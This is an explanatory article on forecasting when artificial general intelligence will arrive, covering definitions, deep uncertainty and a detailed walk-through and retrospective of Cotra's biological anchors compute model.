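# Forecasting AGI Under Deep Uncertainty: Brain Analogies, Measured Trends and Expert Disagreement

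## What is being forecast, and what makes the uncertainty deep

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups have long tried to estimate when it will arrive by surveying experts, running prediction platforms, extending measured trends in AI systems, and comparing the computing power available for AI with the computing that a human brain does. Other people act on these estimates. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) thought it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly.

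The estimates are far apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050. New evidence emerged in the half-year between them, but it explains only part of the gap. The most bullish member of the first group had already given even odds in August that a closely related milestone would be reached before 2029.

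### The targets

Some of the disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. The definition above is close to the one in the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review of the field for RAND, a policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of that review, and the researchers directed and checked it. The review also points out that the definition is weak because nobody has settled which tasks count or how many of them make up "most".

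Forecasters who want a more precise target add conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Shah and colleagues plan for "Exceptional AGI", which matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a still broader definition. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing a system by training it on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity.

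The earlier of the two forecasts above is for the more capable AI. Lifland and colleagues' date for AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks is some two decades before the panel's date for AI at the 90th percentile. The panel's extra conditions on price and commercial availability might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Definitions matter a good deal, but a substantial disagreement about AI itself remains after allowing for them.

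Two other targets recur in the literature. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual term in large surveys of AI researchers. In the AI Impacts research group's surveys, it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Wording affects these forecasts too. The latest round put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2042 and on the automation of every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). An older survey by Müller and Bostrom used HLMI for a weaker condition, machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

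Transformative AI, a term Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some modellers take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the term is defined by effects rather than ability, a collection of narrower systems could qualify without any one of them being AGI. A machine could also pass every test of general ability and still change very little for some years.

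### When a capability exists, spreads and changes society

That last possibility is the reason to keep three dates separate, as Sarma and colleagues do. A capability first exists when some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use the capability widely in products and at work. Visible social change comes when its effects appear in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

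The gap between the dates is also uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than motors, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. But opening a user account requires far less change than reorganising a factory, so the comparison is weak evidence of how soon firms will rebuild their work around AI.

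Some effects could also precede deployment. Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. A company could pass that point before the public had access to the system, so their date is for when the capability exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel required a product on sale, so it was forecasting something nearer to deployment. Forecasts of transformative AI concern the change in society.

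### Timelines and medians

A timeline, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Consider two invented forecasts made at the end of 2026, both with a median of 2046:

| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2031 | 2046 | 2061 |
|---|---|---|---|
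| Narrow forecast | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Wide forecast | 20% | 50% | 65% |

Both forecasts have a median of 2046, but the chance of AGI within five years is about one in thirty under the narrow forecast and one in five under the wide one. That difference matters to somebody deciding whether to have safeguards ready by then. The wide forecast also leaves a 35% chance that AGI comes after 2061 or never. A report that gives only the median omits both facts.

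Median forecasts are often conditional as well. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The figure is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much.

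### Units of compute

Several methods for producing a timeline start from quantities of computation. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 million years to do as many operations as the chip does in one second.

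Forecasters count numbers of this size in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A million seconds is about twelve days, while a billion seconds, three orders of magnitude more, is about 32 years.

Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer spends to produce a model. Running compute is what the finished model needs in order to work, and one can state it as a rate. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, shows the difference. It has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and it learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token in training, and two per parameter for each token that the finished model produces:

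- Training: 6 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or ten H100 chips running flat out for a year.
- Producing one token: 2 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, which a single chip at full speed could do almost three thousand times a second.

Training GPT-3 thus took as much computation as producing some 900 billion tokens with it. Real chips never sustain their full speed, so the practical figures are worse, but training still takes far more computation than producing a token. This difference matters for any comparison with biology, because an estimate of how fast the brain computes is a rate, in FLOP/s, and a further argument is needed to derive the total computation that training would require.

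Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a result that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take a ninth of that two years later. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since some reference year, so it reflects growth in spending and hardware as well as better algorithms. A developer who uses ten times as many FLOP as two years ago, with algorithms nine times as efficient, has 90 times the effective compute.

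### Unknown inputs, unknown models, disputed probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI will arrive when effective compute reaches some threshold, that the threshold lies within a range of four orders of magnitude, and that effective compute grows tenfold every two years. The four orders of magnitude then become eight years of uncertainty about the date. Here the forecaster doesn't know the value of an input, and a model can handle that well by converting a probability distribution over the threshold into one over dates.

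Not knowing the right model is harder to deal with. AGI may require an idea that nobody has had yet, and no amount of compute would be enough without it. AI systems may also speed up AI research so much that past growth rates no longer apply. Widening the threshold's range would not represent either possibility, because both concern the assumption used to turn the threshold into a date.

When a forecast misses, it can be difficult to tell whether the model's parameter settings or its structure is at fault. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published forecasts from a detailed model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They then derived a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic, a leading AI company, from estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR would not have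 been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the miss may be smaller than it looks. The modellers looked for the fault in both the parameter settings and the structure but reached no strong conclusion.

People can also agree on a list of models and still dispute the probability that each is right. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. More data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement if each side can explain the new data in its own way.

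In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where one can calculate the chances, from uncertainty, where one cannot. *Defining uncertainty* (2003), by Warren Walker and co-authors, turned the two categories into a scale. It defines uncertainty as any departure from complete, deterministic knowledge of a system, and grades it by level, from quantities that statistics can describe to total ignorance.

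*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) gives the standard definition of deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that relate the main driving forces, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses almost the same wording. The value of outcomes matters more for deciding what to do than for estimating a date, so AGI timelines are hard to forecast because of the models and the probabilities.

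The definition of deep uncertainty allows people to state probabilities. A Bayesian can attach one to anything, and AGI forecasters do so all the time. But under deep uncertainty, well-informed people state very different probabilities, and there is no accepted procedure for showing which of them is mistaken.

AGI fits the definition of deep uncertainty for several reasons. It has no precedent, so forecasters can't calculate a base rate from earlier cases. There is also no agreed test for it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, but leaves out the capacity to pursue long tasks and to have new scientific insights, so a system could qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids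 choosing a test by settling its question according to whether more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists, so the answer depends on their judgement at the time. Uneven abilities add to the uncertainty because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a system that surpasses people in 80% of domains may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

Forecasters also can't learn much from their past errors, because few long-range forecasts can be checked yet. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared short-range predictions with 18 months of results and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts, and those who predicted too much progress were mostly leaders of AI companies. These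 results are evidence against those who expected slow progress over that period, but they are much weaker evidence about 2040, because skill at questions that resolve within months may not carry over to an event that nobody has seen and whose definition is disputed.

The uncertainty is deeper in some parts of the forecast than in others. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal and specific predicted dates as a poor one, though they note that compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient. A forecaster who starts from compute is therefore starting from something measurable, but must still estimate how much of it AGI would need.

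## From the brain to a training requirement: the six biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took quantities from nature, such as the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, and treated each as a guess at the compute required. She counted a model as transformative if it would, by itself, raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%.

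She published the work as a draft. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced it, she described the particular numbers as "very much in flux" and said that most of her effort had gone into the structure. That structure has three steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need if researchers had to build it with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work. The answer is a probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude.
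2. Project, for each later year, how much compute the largest training run could afford and how far better algorithms would have lowered the requirement.
3. Read off, for each year, the probability that the requirement is within reach.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the procedure treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. It uses biology only in its first step.

### The formula for a brain-sized neural network

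Three of the six anchors suppose that transformative AI will be a neural network much like those of 2020, but scaled up until it does about as much computation as a human brain. For these, Cotra used one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>

The last part, K × P<sup>α</sup>, is the number of data points the model must learn from. H is how many seconds of experience each data point takes, and F is how much computation the model does per second. Multiplying all three gives the total computation needed for training.

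The seconds are "subjective", meaning that each is the time a model takes to do about as much as a person does in one second, such as reading a few words. A model may fit many subjective seconds into one real second, but the computation per subjective second stays the same.

**F, the running compute,** is centred on 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and she multiplied it by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than the brain. The distribution is wide because nobody knows the brain's compute to within a factor of ten.

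**P, the number of parameters,** follows from F. In common network designs, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the model processes an input. Cotra then estimated how many inputs a model working at human speed would process per second. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, and their reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds imply four to ten actions a second. She settled on 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. From that range she chose about 30, towards the upper end, because researchers would try to keep the parameter count down. Dividing F, 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, by 30 gives about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

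**K and α** describe how the amount of data a model needs grows with its size. Researchers had found that this growth was fairly regular, and Cotra extended the pattern far beyond the sizes anyone had tested. In a worked example, she set K at 1,700 and the exponent α at 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

### Effective horizon length

**H, the effective horizon length,** is how much experience it takes to determine whether a change to a learner helped. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after each word, so its horizon is about one subjective second. If a model works on a novel for two subjective years before anyone grades the result, its horizon is two years, and each data point requires running the model for that long. Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several years plausible, and called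 the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota played matches of about 20 minutes but learned with a horizon of about two minutes. It beat people mainly through fast combat, where feedback comes quickly, and its strategy over a whole match was mediocre. Cotra thought a model that handles customer service calls would also need a horizon well below the length of a call, because much of its training would go into learning to produce sensible English.

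Cotra's argument for a long horizon is about how efficiently models learn. Models in 2020 needed far more experience than people do. The Dota system trained on 7,000 subjective years of play, compared with a few years for a professional player. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She doubted that researchers could write such a good learning algorithm by hand, so she thought they would have to train a model to learn well, which is known as meta-learning.

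Evolution appears to have selected animals partly for how well they learned. The result of each trial came only when an animal had lived long enough to reproduce, and generations over the relevant period lasted months or years. If developers face the same problem, a single data point might consist of months or years of experience.

Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter:

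- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as adults praise a child for doing homework, so the learner need not wait for the payoff.
- Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together to reach long-term decisions.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of addition on small numbers could apply them to large ones.
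- The long-range part of a skill may be simple, and so need few of the expensive examples.
- The consequences of an action may take a long time to appear, but the model need not be running while they do.

Much depends on how well skills learned at short horizons transfer to longer ones. In one illustration, Cotra divided horizons into steps, each ten times longer than the one before, from one second to about 32 years. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. No experiment at the time could settle which share was closer to the truth, and Cotra observed that different intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she consulted.

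The formula makes the data requirement strictly proportional to H. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports a later experimental test that supports a slightly different form, in which the requirement is a fixed amount of data plus an amount proportional to the horizon. In this form, some of what a model learns takes the same amount of data however late the feedback comes. Lengthening a very short horizon may therefore increase the data requirement by less than the formula implies, while at long horizons the proportional part dominates.

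### Two cases worked through

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and made each range a separate anchor. The short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium one from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long one from 12 days to 32 years. Within each range, every tenfold step is equally likely, so the midpoints are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year.

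Using the central values above, the number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>14</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>. That is roughly two for each parameter. The training requirement follows:

- Short horizon, H = 32 seconds: 10<sup>16</sup> × 32 × (6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP.
- Long horizon, H = 1 year, or 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds: 10<sup>16</sup> × (3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup>) × (6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

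Cotra's published medians are about 10<sup>31</sup> in the short case and 10<sup>38</sup> in the long one. They come from a simulation that varies all the inputs over their ranges, with F and P rising and falling together, so multiplying the central values gives a somewhat different result. The product is about twice the published median in the long case and twenty times in the short one. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.71 is enough to change the result by a factor of twenty. The two cases differ by six or seven orders of magnitude, nearly all because of H.

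Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She set H at one hour and assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with three billion parameters and 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per subjective second. This gave about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or some $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. She wasn't surprised that nobody had done it, because the skill wasn't worth that much. The example fits her view that meta-learning had achieved little by 2020 because models were too small and horizons too short, though it doesn't rule out a deeper obstacle.

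### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor assumes that training will take about as much computation as a human brain performs on the way to adulthood. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the strategy game StarCraft.

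Cotra thought a median of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was too low, even for someone who accepted the analogy, for three reasons. Existing models already needed hundreds or thousands of lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with a feel for faces, objects and language that evolution supplied, which a model would have to acquire in some other way. Finally, in a comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, the cost of making the artificial version was typically a thousand to a hundred thousand times worse. She raised the median to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, choosing the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily". It rose to 10<sup>28</sup> after she gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already have bought.

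The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized running compute and the long horizon but changes the number of parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, and this anchor gives the model about one parameter per byte instead of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, not through all possible brains, and human researchers might do something similar. With a horizon of one to 32 years, the median requirement is 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP.

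A network with so few parameters would have to use each one millions of times more intensively than current designs do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design one. She took a looser reading more seriously, in which the network is ordinary and the genome only indicates how many of its data points must be long. But on either reading, the video-game learner described above should have cost a little over $2 million, and nobody had produced one despite various attempts, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

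The evolution anchor assumes that developers will do no better than natural selection, and must use as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Those appeared around 600 million years (roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at a typical moment, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm and performing about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. Together they perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP every second, which comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over the whole period.

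She saw clear ways to improve on evolution. Animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She still left the median at 10<sup>41</sup>, partly for simplicity and partly because her estimate omits some computation, such as simulating the DNA of early animals. The lifetime and evolution anchors require no assumptions about model size or horizon, because each estimates total computation directly from biology.

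### Medians and weights

Each of the six anchors gives a distribution. Cotra combined these distributions by weighting each by her probability that it best describes the least compute that would work with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32, times an allowance for less efficient learning | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 5% |
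| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized running compute, one parameter per byte of the genome, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP | 15% |
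| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than even the evolution anchor implies | Not estimated | 10% |

The three horizon anchors have 65% of the weight, so most of the result depends on the formula. Cotra regarded the long horizon as a cautious default, since it assumes that developers find no shortcut around slow feedback. She put an 80% probability on its being enough. She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because the shortcuts listed earlier might plausibly shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred. Shortening it to seconds or minutes would take a factor nearer a million.

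The last 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low, even if developers had the data and training environments they needed. Cotra did not make it larger because machine learning had already made visible progress. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. If machine learning were as inefficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

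These weights are judgements, and Cotra said how far she thought a reasonable person might depart from them. She could see a case for a reserve of 25% instead of 10%, but not 50%. She could also see someone giving only a one-in-three chance, instead of her 80%, that the long horizon or something requiring less compute would work. That person would put most of their probability on 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP or more, and would get a much later forecast from the same model.

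### When the compute becomes affordable

A requirement in FLOP becomes a date only with a projection of what developers will be able to buy. Cotra's has three parts.

She started with the price of hardware, assuming that a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025, allowing for chips that run at about a third of full speed in practice. The price would then halve every two and a half years until a dollar bought 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which she took as the limit for the rest of the century.

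To project willingness to spend, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She cited national efforts such as the Manhattan Project as precedents for the limit. Spending would reach the limit in the early 2040s and could then rise only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

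Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement itself. The main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classifiers. By 2019, researchers needed 44 times less compute to match a landmark result of 2012, which means that the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Many researchers had worked directly on the image benchmark, whereas nobody can measure progress towards a transformative model that does not yet exist. She also set a limit on the total improvement, with more room for the anchors that start out most wasteful:

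| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall, in orders of magnitude | Median requirement by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 | 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP |
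| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP |

A rough calculation for 2036 shows how these inputs produce a date. The largest budget that year would be about $45 billion, and a dollar would buy about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so a developer could afford about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Sixteen years of better algorithms would have cut the short-horizon median from 10<sup>31</sup> to about 2.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If the short-horizon anchor is right, the chance that the compute is affordable by 2036 is a little over one half. The medium-horizon median would still be about 300 times what the developer could afford.

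By 2050 the budget would be about $500 billion, enough to buy about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. That exceeds the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 65%. The overall probability is lower than 65% because each anchor's distribution has a long tail of higher requirements. The long-horizon median would still be about 50 times too expensive.

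### The forecast and what it dates

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute that followed. The chance by 2036 is about 18%. The curve flattens late in the century because hardware prices, spending and algorithms all reach their limits, and because the model assumes transformative AI won't arrive before 2100 in the scenario for which it reserves a 10% probability.

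Cotra's own forecast was close to the model's output. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her inputs with those of forecasting tournament participants, gives the model's probability by 2050 as about 46%. Her personal median was 2050, and her personal probability by 2036 was about 15%. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs, which gave medians of about 2090 and 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, mainly because effective compute has grown faster than she assumed.

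The model estimates only when somebody could afford the training run. Holden Karnofsky used it to estimate when AI will be able to automate the work that drives scientific progress, and in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* he called it the forecast he found most informative. Estimating when such AI will actually exist takes further assumptions, some of which make the date earlier and others later.

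The model leaves out some factors that could make the real date later. It does not separately estimate when suitable data and training environments will exist, though a long-horizon run would need vast numbers of simulated situations that each last months or years, and would have to go much faster than real time to finish. It also does not account for whether a company or government would choose to spend 1% of a large economy on one training run, or whether a regulator would allow it. And because it includes economic growth only as a fixed 3% a year, it cannot be used to estimate how soon a trained system would spread through the economy.

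Accounting for other omissions could make the forecast date earlier. The halving times are fixed inputs, so in the model, AI that is useful but not yet transformative cannot speed up research on chips or algorithms, or enlarge the economy that pays for them. The six anchors also estimate only the compute needed to train a single model that is transformative on its own. A collection of narrower systems might need less.

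## Which assumptions move the date, and how the 2020 forecast has fared

Cotra's median of 2052 depends on how much effective compute transformative AI needs and how fast effective compute grows. The growth rate affects the date more than most of the biological assumptions do.

### From a gap to a number of years

Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor, g, every year, and transformative AI needs 10<sup>G</sup> times as much of it as the largest training run uses today. After T years, developers will have g<sup>T</sup> times as much as today. They reach the requirement when g<sup>T</sup> = 10<sup>G</sup>, and taking logarithms to base ten gives:

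T = G / log<sub>10</sub> g

The wait in years is the number of orders of magnitude still to cross, divided by the number that effective compute gains each year.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective on the forecast puts the total growth in effective compute needed from 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, roughly what Cotra's inputs imply, it gains 0.38 orders of magnitude a year and reaches twelve in about 32 years, in 2052. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, as the retrospective estimates from later data, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and reaches twelve in about 12 years, in 2032. Both dates are only illustrative because they assume constant growth.

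A tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by 2.6 years at the slow rate and by about one year at the fast rate. Under the lifetime anchor, the requirement is proportional to the estimate of the brain's computing speed, so a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by the same amount. The effect is larger under the three horizon anchors, because Cotra's formula also derives the number of parameters from the running compute. Under those anchors, a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's speed multiplies the training requirement by 10<sup>1.8</sup>, or about 63, which adds 4.7 years at the slow rate and 1.7 at the fast rate.

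The same calculation works for each anchor, starting from the 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that trained GPT-3 in 2020:

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 | Date at 2.4× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 4.5 | 2032 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 7.5 | 2040 | 2027 |
| Genome | 10 | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 11 | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 14.5 | 2058 | 2034 |
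| Evolution | 17.5 | 2066 | 2037 |

Choosing between the short and the long horizon changes the forecast date by seven years at the fast growth rate and by eighteen at the slow rate. Eighteen years is nearly as much as the twenty extra years the slow rate takes to cover twelve orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten argues that differences between the horizon anchors matter very little compared with algorithmic progress, which is a fair description of the results at the fast rate but not of the model as Cotra ran it.

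The fast column also provides a rough test of the anchors. If the later growth estimates are right, effective compute passed the lifetime median in 2024. The world economy is still growing far more slowly than 30% a year. The model estimates only when someone could afford the training run, so a two-year lag does not refute the lifetime anchor, but each further year without such growth is evidence against it. On the same estimates, effective compute reaches the short-horizon median in 2027.

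Astral Codex Ten considers an anchor with a horizon of seconds already ruled out, because METR's tests show AI systems doing tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of tasks that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a learner needs for each data point. A model could learn mostly from quick feedback and still complete long tasks.

### The inputs against later data

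The growth estimate of 10.7 comes from Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years, which John Crox used in 2025 to update a related model. Cotra's comparable estimate follows from the halving and doubling times in her report.

| Input | Cotra's assumption from 2025 | Yearly growth it implies | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years | 1.4× | Fairly close to hers |
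| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3× | Fairly close to hers |
| Length of training runs | Left out | None | Growing |
| Physical compute (product of the above) | | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | About 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | | About 2.4× | 10.7× |

The retrospective states that Cotra expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, but her inputs of 1.41, 1.32 and 1.3 multiply to about 2.4. The 3.6 figure is the later estimate for physical compute alone and seems to have been used here by mistake. The error makes her forecast look better than it was. At 3.6-fold growth, twelve orders of magnitude take 22 years, and her forecast would be off by about ten years instead of twenty.

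Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the 2020 forecast's error to its assumption about algorithmic progress. In the constant-growth calculation, however, the errors in algorithmic progress and physical compute are of similar size. Correcting algorithmic progress alone raises growth to 5.6-fold and brings the date to 2036, while correcting physical compute alone brings it to 2038.

However, they are not equally well established. The rates in the table apply only from 2025. Cotra expected much faster growth before then. Hadshar, who co-wrote a detailed comparison of Cotra's inputs with other people's, quotes her as saying that spending on the largest run would double about every six months. For 2025, Cotra projected spending of $1 billion at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, which gives 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Five years of 3.6-fold annual growth from GPT-3 gives about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>,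 so her projection of physical compute up to 2025 was slightly high if anything. Her slow rate applies to the years after 2025, most of which have not happened yet.

Her total for 2025 may have been about right because two errors offset each other. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by 2022 she had raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 nearly tenfold. Her original figure was based on a chip that was about to be replaced by one offering two to three times as much computation per dollar. It also used rental prices two to three times what large companies pay, and it assumed that chips would run at a third of full speed, when developers were by then reaching about half. She had also become less confident that anyone would run a $1 billion training run by 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run as of 2023 cost less than a tenth of that.

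The error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is already visible in the years since the forecast. Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient at 1.3-fold annual growth, but about 240 times as efficient at threefold annual growth.

### Why algorithmic progress was too low

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten reproduces the passage describing her other evidence. Hernandez and Brown's study had also found that the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. She knew of one other systematic study, from 2013, which covered six areas of computing. She did not examine it closely, partly because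 most of it predated the success of neural networks, and relied on a colleague's summary, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

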